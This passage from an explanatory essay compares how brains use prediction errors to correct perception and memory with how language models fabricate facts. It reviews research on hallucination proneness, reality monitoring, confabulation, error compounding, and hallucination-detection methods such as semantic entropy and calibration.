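Two findings by Powers and colleagues make it less likely that voice-hearers simply say "yes" more readily. Brain areas that respond to real tones were more active when people reported an absent tone than when they correctly reported none, although expecting a tone might raise activity in those areas without anyone hearing it. In their model, the groups also differed in perception but showed no difference in how they turned perceptions into answers.

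A larger study has since reproduced the main pattern. In *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations*, Martin, Fisher and colleagues (2026) tested 447 people online, pairing tones with pictures of spiders or flowers. Participants more prone to hallucinations more often reported hearing tones that were absent, and they relied more on their priors. The effect was small, with each standard deviation of proneness associated with about an eighth of a standard deviation more reliance on priors. More anxious participants showed the opposite tendency. People who feared spiders seemed to acquire the false expectation faster when the pictures showed spiders, but they also lost it faster once the pictures stopped predicting tones. Martin and colleagues had not predicted this pattern, and they say their explanation, that threat speeds up learning in both directions,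 needs further testing.

### Telling imagined images from seen ones

If imagining and seeing use the same model, the brain needs some way to tell whether its current activity reflects something real. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, explain why the brain might still use one model for both. Someone who imagines turning a couch to get it through a doorway needs everything she has learned about how objects look and move. Reusing the perceptual system is more efficient than duplicating all of that knowledge in a separate system for imagination.

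In 1910 Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects there. They mistook the pictures for their own imagination. Modern attempts to repeat this are difficult because participants start looking for real images once they suspect there are any. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, avoided this problem by asking each person only once whether a real pattern had been on the screen. Participants imagined a striped pattern, tilted left or right, while watching flickering noise. The question came after the tenth and last trial, during which a real pattern slowly faded in.

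Of the 272 people in the final sample, those imagining the same tilt as the real pattern judged it real 41% of the time, compared with 25% for those imagining the opposite tilt. When the tilts matched, people who judged the pattern real rated their imagery as more vivid than the others did (3.1 versus 2.2 on a five-point scale). If the brain discounted what it was deliberately imagining, matching imagery should have made the real pattern harder to notice.

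Dijkstra and Fleming conclude that the brain adds imagined and seen signals together and treats the result as real if it exceeds a threshold. Imagery is usually too weak to reach the threshold, so people rarely mistake it for something they see. In another experiment the screen showed only noise, yet about 40 of the 339 people in the final sample reported that a real pattern was present. They rated their imagery as more vivid than the others did, as the threshold account predicts.

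Brain scans have since identified where this signal might arise. For *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (2025), Nadine Dijkstra and colleagues asked people in a scanner to imagine a striped pattern and then say whether one was on the screen, which was true half the time. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region of visual cortex near the temples, reflected the combined strength of imagined and seen signals. Its fluctuations predicted, trial by trial, when people confused imagination with perception. According to Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*, the researchers think that another region, the anterior insula, compares this signal with the threshold. They have yet to show that stimulating the fusiform gyrus changes what people take to be real.

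Signal strength cannot fully explain how the brain tells imagination from perception. *Imagery* (2026) points out that people can vividly imagine impossible objects without believing in them, and that they can summon and move their images at will. But control is not a perfect cue either, because some images come to mind involuntarily and people also direct their attention to real things. Dijkstra and colleagues therefore expect the brain to weigh several imperfect cues.

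These experiments complicate the view that error signals keep perception accurate. The noise on the screen contained no stripes, so vividly imagining them should have produced a large prediction error, yet some people still reported stripes. Correcting the content of a perception and judging its source appear to be separate tasks, and either can fail alone. For example, a patient with Charles Bonnet syndrome sees a costumed figure without sensory evidence for it, but knows it is unreal.

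### Memories and explanations that no signal corrects

When someone remembers last week's lunch, the lunch is no longer there to produce prediction errors. Spens and Burgess (2024), in *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*, argue that remembering is a form of generation. In their simulation, one network represents the hippocampus and stores an event after a single exposure. It later replays stored events to train a second network, representing the cortex, to rebuild them from a compressed description. Recall gradually comes to depend on the second network, which has learned what such events are usually like.

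In this model, prediction error matters mainly while the event is happening. In the fuller version of the model, the hippocampus records in detail only what the cortical network predicts badly, and stores the rest as concepts. Someone who meets a strange animal in a forest would store the animal's appearance but only the idea of a forest, and would fill in ordinary trees later. When the researchers raised the error threshold for storing a detail, the model kept fewer details and its memories moved closer to the typical case. Handwritten digits also became more alike within each class after recall, although the network never received class labels. Spens and Burgess (2026), in *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, found similar distortions in a model that remembers stories.

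People make a comparable error when they remember lists of related words. In 1995 Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott, building on earlier work by James Deese, read people lists such as "bed, rest, awake", in which every word was associated with a missing one, here "sleep". People recalled the missing word 40% of the time in the first experiment and 55% of the time in the second, which used longer lists. On later recognition tests, participants often said with high confidence that they had heard the missing words.

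Spens and Burgess reproduced this effect after training their cortical network on the words of simple stories. When asked to recall a list, the model often included the missing word, because the compressed description that generated "bed" and "rest" also tended to generate "sleep". Longer lists made the error more likely, as they do in people. Such a false memory is a good but incorrect prediction of what was on the list, and it can't be corrected by checking the list, which is no longer available.

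Brain damage can make such errors much more extreme. Patients who confabulate may describe a day at the office when they have spent it in hospital, and some try to leave for meetings that do not exist. They are not lying, and their stories often contain real memories from the wrong time. Confabulation is common in Korsakoff syndrome, a memory disorder usually caused by alcoholism and malnutrition, and after damage to the lower part of the frontal lobes. Many other patients with severe amnesia simply say they cannot remember. Memory loss alone therefore does not cause confabulation, and most researchers think a failure to check what comes to mind also contributes.

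People also invent explanations of their own behaviour. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a patient whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain. The researchers showed a snow scene to the right half and a chicken's claw to the left half, which controlled his speech. His left hand, guided by the right half, chose a picture of a shovel. When they asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out a chicken shed.

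Healthy people do something similar. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. Most people missed most of the swaps and justified a choice they had not made, sometimes by naming a feature that only the wrong face had. They had a sensory signal this time, since the wrong face was in front of them, but nothing they could see directly contradicted their account of their motives.

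### The feeling of knowing

People often avoid inventing an answer because they can tell they don't have one. In 1965 the psychologist Joseph Hart asked students general-knowledge questions and, when they could not answer, asked whether they would recognise the answer if they saw it. They later picked the right answer more often for the questions where they had said they would recognise it. This feeling of knowing gives people some information about their memory before they have retrieved anything from it.

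It also lets them decline to answer quickly. Sam Glucksberg and Michael McCloskey found in 1981 that people say "I don't know" fastest when nothing relevant comes to mind, so they don't need a stored record of what they don't know. People took longer when the experimenters had explicitly taught them that a fact was unknown, apparently because they had something to retrieve and consider.

Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith showed in 1996 that people use their confidence to decide which answers to give. When people could skip questions and lost money for mistakes, they gave fewer answers, but a larger share of their answers were right. Skipping helped much less on questions chosen to mislead, where confidence was a poor guide to correctness.

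Koriat argued that the feeling of knowing depends on how much comes to mind, whether or not it is correct, so many wrong associations can feel like knowledge. Memories also lack labels identifying their source. According to the theory summarised in *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring*, people infer the source from cues such as a memory's sensory detail and the mental effort involved in producing it. In the model of Spens and Burgess, an item feels familiar if the cortical network can predict it well, but a more definite judgement requires unique details from the hippocampus. This may explain why "sleep" feels like part of the list. Confidence about perception also has limits, judging by the title of Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*.

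Predictive processing does not yet explain the feeling of knowing in as much detail as it explains illusions. Precision is a natural candidate for explaining it, since precision measures how reliable an estimate is. But the brain weights visual signals by their precision automatically, whereas people who judge that they have forgotten a name can report that judgement and use it to decide to stay silent. Showing that precision weighting gives rise to such judgements would require evidence beyond the experiments on perception.

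### Disputes over the theory

Critics object that predictive processing can accommodate almost any result. In the chair example, for instance, an overly precise expectation and an undervalued signal both led to an estimate of 212 cm. A researcher who can choose the prior and both precisions after seeing the data can fit most behaviour. Friston has accepted a version of this criticism for his free-energy principle, the broader claim that living things act to keep a measure of surprise low. In his view, the principle is mathematical and experiments cannot refute it; they can test only specific models built on it.

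The specific models make risky predictions. *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature* (Nejat, Maier and colleagues, 2026) describes some versions in which cells in the upper layers of the cortex send prediction errors onwards in fast rhythms, while cells in the deeper layers handle predictions using slower ones. Yet researchers use words such as "surprise", "novelty" and "error" inconsistently. If a neuron responds less to a repeated sound, one laboratory may call this successful prediction and another adaptation, a simple loss of responsiveness after repeated use.

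A test with sequences of tones can distinguish prediction from adaptation. When a listener hears three identical tones followed by a different one, the last tone is surprising, but it also stimulates neurons that the earlier tones have not fatigued. If the experimenter repeats this sequence many times and then plays four identical tones, the last tone breaks the larger pattern even though it repeats the one before it. Adaptation cannot easily explain a strong response to that tone, so this "global" surprise is a better test of prediction.

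The literature supports predictive processing less strongly for global surprises. Nejat and colleagues had ten language models score how well 31 papers agreed with three hypotheses: that prediction suppresses neural responses, that prediction errors travel up the cortex, and that these errors occur throughout the brain. Average scores were positive for all three but lower for global surprises, with the largest drop for the hypothesis that errors travel up the cortex. The hypothesis that errors occur throughout the brain had the weakest support overall. The scores reflect what the papers claim, and the set included influential theoretical papers by supporters of the theory, so the scores probably overstate the experimental evidence.

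Evidence for neurons dedicated to signaling prediction errors is also mixed. In 2012 Georg Keller and colleagues found cells in the visual cortex of mice that responded when the scene stopped moving while the mouse kept running, which looks like an error signal. In 2021 Tomaso Muzzu and Aman Saleem argued that the cells' preferences for particular visual features could explain these responses. The brain could still correct its predictions without a separate class of error cells, but predictive processing would lose one of its most testable claims.

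Researchers also disagree about how to explain psychosis. The experiments with absent tones suggest that priors are too strong, while other researchers argue that weak priors leave patients with a stream of unexplained prediction errors. Evidence for weak priors includes the hollow-mask illusion, in which most people see the inside of a mask as a normal, protruding face. People with schizophrenia are more likely to see that it is hollow, as if their expectation of a normal face had less influence.

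Supporters of both accounts reply that a person could have weak priors at one level of the brain's hierarchy and strong priors at another. Powers and colleagues suggest this may explain the inconsistent results, and their own findings fit it, since voice-hearing and psychosis affected different levels of their model. But findings also differ on which strong priors matter. *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* (2026) contrasts experiments in which hallucination-prone people relied more on what the task had just taught them with others in which they seemed to expect speech in general. The weight that Powers and colleagues estimated is also a ratio, so a high value could mean that the brain treated the expectation as too precise or the sound as not precise enough. Unless researchers measure the two precisions separately and state in advance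 which level they expect to be affected, each account can explain the other's results.

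## Whether language models lack the error signals that brains use

Predictive processing suggests an explanation of fabrication that does not involve counting facts. Brains and language models both generate what they expect, but the senses keep correcting a brain's expectations, while a chatbot may receive no correction as it writes a reply. If that is the main difference, developers could reduce fabrication by supplying the missing signals. But language models do learn from prediction errors, so it matters which signals are missing.

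### Errors in training and errors in use

A base model receives an error signal for every token it learns to predict. If a document gives a woman's date of birth as 12 March, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make that date more likely next time. This resembles the predictive processing account of perception, in which the brain makes a prediction, compares it with sensory input and revises it. But training compares the prediction with a text, not with the event, so if the document had the wrong date, training would make the wrong date more likely.

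A trained model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Software samples a date, perhaps 3 July, and adds it to the text, and the model continues from there. In the earlier example, the woman saw the chair at 260 cm regardless of what she expected. A model writing without outside help receives only its own latest token as new input, so there may be nothing to contradict a false one.

### Acting and seeing what happens

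Theorists who study this gap often draw on active inference, Friston's extension of predictive processing to action. An animal can act to make its senses match its expectations, but it can also act to learn. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* (2026) describes a version in which an agent chooses actions both to reach outcomes it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty. For example, someone who is unsure where a chair is in the dark can reach for it, and if her hand meets empty air, she can learn from the prediction error.

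Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, argue that language models fit this theory except that their actions only weakly affect what they later perceive. They treat training as perception and output as action, since a model's text changes the world when people publish it or follow its advice. But developers train a new model only about once a year, and little of the old model's effect on the world is reflected in the new one's training.

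Kulveit and his co-authors attribute fabrication partly to the mixture of texts that a model learns from. They compare training to overhearing conversations that switch every few minutes between different years, places and speakers. Someone who hears that a woman drew her sword and threatened some heretics cannot tell whether the speaker is describing history, a fantasy novel or a video game, so a good predictor has to keep all three possibilities open. They add that a model's output becomes part of its input, so the model is like a person who cannot tell her own actions from outside influences. They suggest presenting training documents in a more stable context and marking which words the model produced.

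The mixture of texts could explain why a model slips from fact into fiction, but not why it gives wrong dates for Kalai's birthday. A question about a real person's birthday leaves little doubt that the answer should be factual, and a clearer context would not supply the date. Marking the model's own words is not enough either, because chat formats already do this and models still place extra confidence in answers labelled as their own.

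In *Generating meaning* (2024), Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, including Andy Clark and Karl Friston, see a deeper difference. They argue that living things have to predict the sensory consequences of their own actions, so every action tests their model of the world, whereas generative AI learns passively from data others have collected. Kulveit and colleagues consider the difference a matter of degree and expect it to shrink as developers train models on conversations with users or update them continuously during use.

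A tighter feedback loop would not necessarily make a model more truthful. In one route that Kulveit and colleagues describe, a model's output appears on the web and can end up in its successor's training text. If that output includes a false birthday, training will reward the successor for predicting it, which reduces prediction error without correcting the falsehood. People don't learn most dates and names by acting on the world either. They read them or hear them from others, much as a model does, and the chance to check protects them from error.

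### What correction requires

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, makes the chance to check the central issue. Philosophers have long debated whether a language model's words refer to anything in the world. Reynolds argues that even if they do, it doesn't follow that anything would catch a new mistake. A system has "corrective control" over a subject only if it can detect and repair fresh errors about it. The system here includes the model and any records, tools, checkers or human reviewers that can still affect the answer. Reynolds lists five requirements:

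- **Access:** information about the fact reaches the system.
- **Detection:** the system can register a mismatch between the fact and its output.
- **Independence:** the check does not simply repeat the error it is meant to find.
- **Attribution:** the mismatch is specific enough to guide a response.
- **Uptake:** the response improves the output in time.

All five requirements have to work together. Reynolds gives the example of a thermometer with a separate monitor that correctly reports when the readings drift. If everyone ignores the alerts, the system meets the first four but still cannot correct itself.

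A coding assistant that runs its program, sees a test fail and rewrites the faulty line can meet all five if the test is good. Sampling several answers from one model and choosing the most common makes the output more consistent but gives no access to the fact. A search engine can provide that access, but the check is only apparent if the index is outdated or the passage merely resembles the answer.

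Developers can train a model by reinforcement learning against unit tests or a proof checker, and during that training a real mismatch changes the model. Once training ends, the model keeps what it learned but no longer has the checker. It may do arithmetic better than before, but nothing will flag an error in a new sum. A user's correction during a chat normally lasts only as long as the conversation.

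Reynolds also predicts that models will tend to invent exact quotations, identifiers and lists of authors, because training should preserve these less well than the general patterns of a subject. Readers need these details to check a claim. Along with limited memory, this could help explain invented references. Reynolds proposes experiments but reports none on real systems, and concedes that a simpler theory, based on how much relevant information reaches the system, could make some of the same predictions.

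### Whether errors must compound

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has a more pessimistic argument about generation without correction. At a New York University seminar in September 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he declared that language models that write one token after another are "doomed". PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes the formula on his slide. If each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

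P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 0.1% per token, the chance that 1,000 tokens are all correct is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 10,000 tokens it is about 0.005%. LeCun describes the problem on his slide as "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The arithmetic is correct, but Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that it depends on three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the text never recovers from an error. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann LeCun*).

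Miranda suggests a model in which a text is either on track or off track and can recover from errors. If it goes off track with probability e at each token and recovers with probability r, the chance of being on track approaches r/(e + r). The table uses an error rate of 0.1% and, for illustration, a recovery rate of 1%.

| Length in tokens | On track at the end, no recovery | On track at the end, with recovery |
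|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 91% |

Even a small chance of recovery therefore prevents the collapse. The text may still contain errors before the final answer, but these matter little if the reader sees only that answer. Miranda offers this as a hypothesis to test and reports no measurements.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum had made a similar objection in *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed"*, arguing that a model that writes out its reasoning can detect a wrong answer and revise it, so the probability of error can fall as the text grows. Another replied that small differences between a model's text and human text still accumulate, until the text reaches situations that the training data rarely covered. On this view, models should recover well from slips in grammar, because human writers often make a slip and then carry on correctly.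 They should recover less well in fields such as science, where authors leave their false starts out of what they publish.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how errors accumulate. Models received a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of many common words. In every turn, the model was given one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt contained all the necessary knowledge, and most models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet without step-by-step reasoning, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

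The models' error rate rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even though the scoring did not penalise a model for starting from a wrong total. Larger models were just as vulnerable. One mistake therefore made the next more likely, so for these models the problem was in one respect worse than in LeCun's formula, which treats errors as independent.

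Unlike non-reasoning models, versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering were as accurate at turn 100 when all their previous answers were wrong as when they were all right. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers, and deleting the history also helped non-reasoning models. The improvement may therefore have come more from ignoring old mistakes than from detecting them. Telling a model to check its work did not fully solve the problem.

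Sinha and colleagues also asked models to perform many additions within a single turn. GPT-5, reasoning before it answered, completed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, while DeepSeek-V3 could not complete more than six without writing out its reasoning. Under LeCun's assumptions, GPT-5's result would require an error rate of about 0.01% per step. Either errors had become very rare or the model was repairing some of them. In both cases, long outputs were possible without a major redesign.

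The formula also explains short fabrications poorly. A stranger's birthday takes only a few tokens, and nearly all the risk of error falls on the date rather than on the words "She was born on". Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) similarly propose in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that a few consequential tokens carry most of the risk, though they support this with other people's results, not new measurements.

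LeCun's alternative would not supply the missing date either. He wants systems to search for a good answer before writing, using a function that scores how badly an answer fits a question. In the 2024 interview he noted that the reward models used in post-training are already functions of this kind, though developers use them only in training. If such a function were trained on text that never mentions the woman's birthday, it would have no basis for scoring one date as a better fit than another. According to Brown University (2026), LeCun also wants systems to learn from images, video and other data to predict the results of actions. That might teach them a lot about objects such as chairs, but a video of a chair contains no information about a stranger's date of birth.

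### Signals that reach a model in use

A model in use sometimes has evidence to check its output against. The prompt stays the same whatever the model writes, so it can contradict a false step much as the senses contradict a false expectation. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), researchers planted errors in the reasoning of models with 7 to 671 billion parameters. Every model corrected some of them. One, for example, wrote that the problem specified a discount of 30%, not 50%. But the planted errors still made every model except DeepSeek-R1 noticeably less accurate overall.

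There is evidence that current models have at least a weak form of internal error checking, although Barros (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate*, asserts that they have none. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), small programs called probes read a model's internal states to predict whether a step in its arithmetic was wrong. On a set of school mathematics problems, 178 of the 200 steps the probe flagged were wrong. When the researchers prompted the model to reconsider, it fixed at most 11.8% of those errors. The internal states contained a usable warning, but the model's uptake of it, in Reynolds's terms, was poor.

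Wrong answers in the context can also mislead a model. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) inserted wrong answers into conversations, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply, without indicating that they were wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro performed up to 40% worse, often repeating the inserted mistake. Across the study, performance fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. Gemini was allowed to reason before answering, so reasoning does not always protect a model from earlier errors. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) contrasts the result for Qwen3 with an earlier finding that models do not recover after going wrong in a conversation.

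Training can make a model less dependent on what it has already written. Nam and colleagues further trained small models on conversations with planted mistakes and rewarded them for correct answers. These models did 43–60% better in misleading conversations than models given the same kind of training without the mistakes. Training therefore partly determines whether a model can resist a false context, but a model could work out the answers to most of the problems in this study from the question.

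Tools can supply evidence that neither the prompt nor the weights contain. A failed test or a search result adds text to the context that the model did not write and that can contradict its draft. So the claim that language models lack error signals is accurate for a model writing without tools, but not for every deployed system. People also invent things when no error signal reaches them, as when they confidently explain why they chose a photograph that they did not choose.

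### What the theorems and the brain theory have in common

The statistical bounds in *Innovation* and related papers assume that nothing beyond the training text helps a model tell true unseen statements from false ones. A further signal matters only if it changes that. Let X be the training text, y an unseen statement, and Z any signal that arrives later. If Z carries no information about y beyond what X already contains, then

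Pr(y is true | X, Z) = Pr(y is true | X)

and the statement is no more or less likely to be true than before. If this holds for every unseen statement, the model has no better basis for choosing among them, however many error signals it receives. An error signal helps a model state new truths only where it carries information about the fact in question.

Each date starts with a 1/365 probability of being a stranger's birthday. Longer reasoning does not change this, because the model reasons from the prompt, its weights and random numbers, none of which depend on the missing date. A failed code test provides no information about the date either. If someone who knows the stranger replies that 3 July is wrong, the probability of each remaining date rises only slightly, to 1/364. An accurate birth record gives the correct date.

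This is why Kalai and colleagues can apply their inequality to models that reason or search. Reasoning or search can make valid statements easier to recognise, which lowers the minimum error rate. When it turns up nothing relevant, the minimum stays the same.

Predictive processing implies the same about brains. Someone who has never learned a stranger's birthday has only a prior to go on, like the woman looking for her chair in complete darkness. Their senses carry no information about the date, so no prediction error can correct a guess, and even perfect weighting of signals would leave them with 365 equally likely dates.

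However, a person who does not know a birthday does not have to guess a date, and neither does a model. Suppose a system samples two dates, with every date equally likely, and answers only if they match. They match once in 365 times, so the system states a wrong date in about 0.27% of cases, compared with 99.7% if it always answered. Neither sample contains any information about the birthday, but their disagreement shows that the model does not know it. The system fabricates less because it states fewer new dates, as the theorems require. The check would work less well if the model strongly favored one date without evidence. For example, if it gave half its probability to 1 January, both samples would be 1 January a quarter of the time.

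When a person is asked for someone's birthday, usually no date comes to mind. She notices that she does not know it and says so instead of inventing one, so she rarely needs to compare two guesses. Neither she nor the model receives outside correction on this question, so a lack of outside error signals cannot explain why only the model names a date.

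## Whether a model can tell what it knows from what it does not

People decline to name a stranger's birthday because they sense that they don't know it. A language model with a comparable signal could decline the questions it would get wrong and still give most of its right answers. Without that signal, it could fabricate less only by answering fewer questions overall, including those it would get right.

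*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, provided early evidence for such a signal. Its P(True) method shows a model one of its own answers next to some alternatives and asks whether the answer is true. The probability the model gives to the word "True" serves as its confidence. Later researchers looked for the signal inside the network and measured how many errors it misses.

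### How a model recognises a name

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Google's Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of them active at once. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features were active almost only on known entities, and others almost only on unknown ones. One feature in the second group responded to Wilson Brown, an invented player, and to a film called "20 Angry Men".

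These features influence what the model does. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat version of the smallest model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and removing it made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" feature led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were similar but weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The autoencoders were trained on activations from the base model, which had no refusal training. A base model therefore already represents whether a name is familiar, and post-training seems to connect that signal to refusal.

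Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A "can't answer" response is active by default when a user asks a question. A name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which suppress the default and let the model answer. Claude declines to say which sport Michael Batkin plays because his unfamiliar name doesn't activate these features. When the researchers activated them artificially, Claude quite consistently replied that Batkin plays chess.

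The same mechanism can fail without interference when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. This suggests that limited memory is not the only cause of invented references. It may also explain why DeepSeek-V3 guessed at the birthday of Adam Kalai, whose name appears on many papers. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts.

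Whether a model refuses depends on the kind of question as well as on how familiar the name is. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models about invented entities, using 15 kinds of relation, such as which instrument a musician plays. All the names were equally unknown, yet the models invented answers much more often for some relations than for others. They did so most for relations in which one simple transformation turns the model's representation of any subject into an answer (correlations of 0.58 to 0.84). Such a transformation also produces an answer for an invented name. A question that makes an answer easy to produce can therefore override the model's general signal that a name is unknown.

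The signal also has little effect on a model's answers about its own knowledge. When asked whether they were sure they knew an entity, the Gemma models leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities. Ferrando and colleagues could shift these answers only slightly by changing the features.

They also found a feature whose activity before an answer helps predict whether the answer will be wrong. Researchers usually score such predictors by AUROC. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The feature in Gemma reached 0.73, so it ranks the wrong answer above the right one in roughly a quarter of such pairs.

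### Grouping answers by meaning

Another method needs no access to a model's internals. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, look at how much a model's answers vary when it answers the same question repeatedly:

1. Sample several answers to the question. The researchers used ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A language model can make this judgement.
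3. Find the share p of the answers in each group.
4. Add up −p ln p over the groups. The total is the semantic entropy.

The table applies this to three invented sets of ten answers.

| Question | Answers grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | Paris 10 | 0 |
| A stranger's birthday | 3 July 4, 15 June 3, 1 January 2, 9 May 1 | 1.28 |
| Winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature | Haruki Murakami 10 | 0 |

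A system can abstain when the entropy exceeds a chosen threshold, here perhaps 0.5. Grouping the answers by meaning prevents the method from counting "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" as different answers, which would make the model appear uncertain when it is not.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. A classifier trained to spot errors from the model's internal states also scored 0.69, and it did worse when the test questions differed from its training questions. Semantic entropy avoids that weakness because it needs no labelled examples.

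The grouping can go wrong. One model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998". The method counted these as different answers and flagged a correct response. Sampling ten answers also takes a lot of compute. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) therefore trains simple classifiers to estimate semantic entropy from a model's internal states. This takes much less compute but is less accurate than the most compute-intensive methods.

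### Errors that a model repeats

The Nobel prize in the table went to Jon Fosse, but all ten answers agree on the wrong winner, so the semantic entropy is zero. The calculation uses only the spread of the answers, so it cannot distinguish a repeated error from a repeated correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues accept this, since they designed the method for arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, not errors a model learned from false text or bad reasoning. Guo and Li's memory theorem predicts another source of stable errors, because some falsehoods get exactly the same score as remembered facts.

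Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested how often errors persist when a question is asked in different ways. They took questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly and varied the wording, instructions and sampling settings. They called an error recoverable if any version produced the right answer. With ten rewordings of each question, 62% of errors were recoverable and 36% were persistent, which meant the model always gave a wrong answer and never expressed doubt.

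Much of the error that looks persistent disappears when a model is invited to say "I don't know". With that instruction added, only 4% of errors remained persistent, while in 32% of cases the model never found the answer but admitted uncertainty at least once. On average, seven detectors based on uncertainty still missed about half of the remaining persistent errors, compared with 36% of the recoverable ones. They flagged admissions of uncertainty most readily, but readers can notice those without a detector. On persistent errors, detectors that used signals from inside the model performed best, and those that used the wording of the answer performed worst.

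A recoverable error does not prove that the model knew the answer. For the typical recoverable question, only 13 to 17% of rewordings produced a right answer. With so many attempts, some of those right answers could be lucky guesses.

Detectors that rely on a model's uncertainty can also miss fabrications in long answers, because they work best on the first in a run. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured semantic entropy on fabrications in long texts by Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Entropy was 28 to 34% lower on fabrications that directly followed another than on the first in a run, and the later ones were almost four times as common. Once a false claim is in the text, the model continues from it, and its uncertainty about the next word falls again within one token.

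### Calibration without discrimination

Discrimination, as Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use the term in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, is a model's ability to give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. A model can be calibrated without it, like a forecaster who announces the average chance of rain every morning but cannot tell wet days from dry ones.

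Suppose three models answer the same ten questions, and each gets seven right and three wrong. All three are perfectly calibrated, but they distribute their confidence differently. Each can reduce its errors only by withholding every answer below a confidence threshold.

| Confidence scores | AUROC | Right answers lost to leave at most one error | Right answers lost to leave no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
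| 70% on all ten | 0.5 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| 80% on five (4 right), 60% on five (3 right) | 0.62 | 3 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| 100% on seven (all right), 0% on three (all wrong) | 1 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The model in the middle row can remove two of its three errors by withholding the five answers at 60%, but it would also withhold three right answers. Of the five answers it still gives, one is wrong.

Yona and colleagues simulated the same problem with 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. They gave correct and wrong answers overlapping confidence scores, adjusted the scores to be almost perfectly calibrated, and obtained an AUROC of 0.71. To cut wrong answers from 25% to 5% of all questions, the simulated model had to discard 52% of its correct answers.

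The model would then answer 36% of all questions correctly and 5% wrongly, so about 12% of its answers would be false. According to a calculation from the same distributions, it would have to discard more than 95% of its valid answers to reduce that share to 5%.

The share of valid answers lost falls as a model gets better at telling its correct answers from its errors. In the simulation, it is about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and drops below 5% only at 0.95 or more. Published results for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. Researchers still disagree about whether models can ever separate truths from errors perfectly. Yona and colleagues conjecture that they may not, citing evidence that classifiers trained to detect truth from a model's internal states transfer poorly to new kinds of question. Others reply that models do represent the truth and that researchers need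 better tools to read it.

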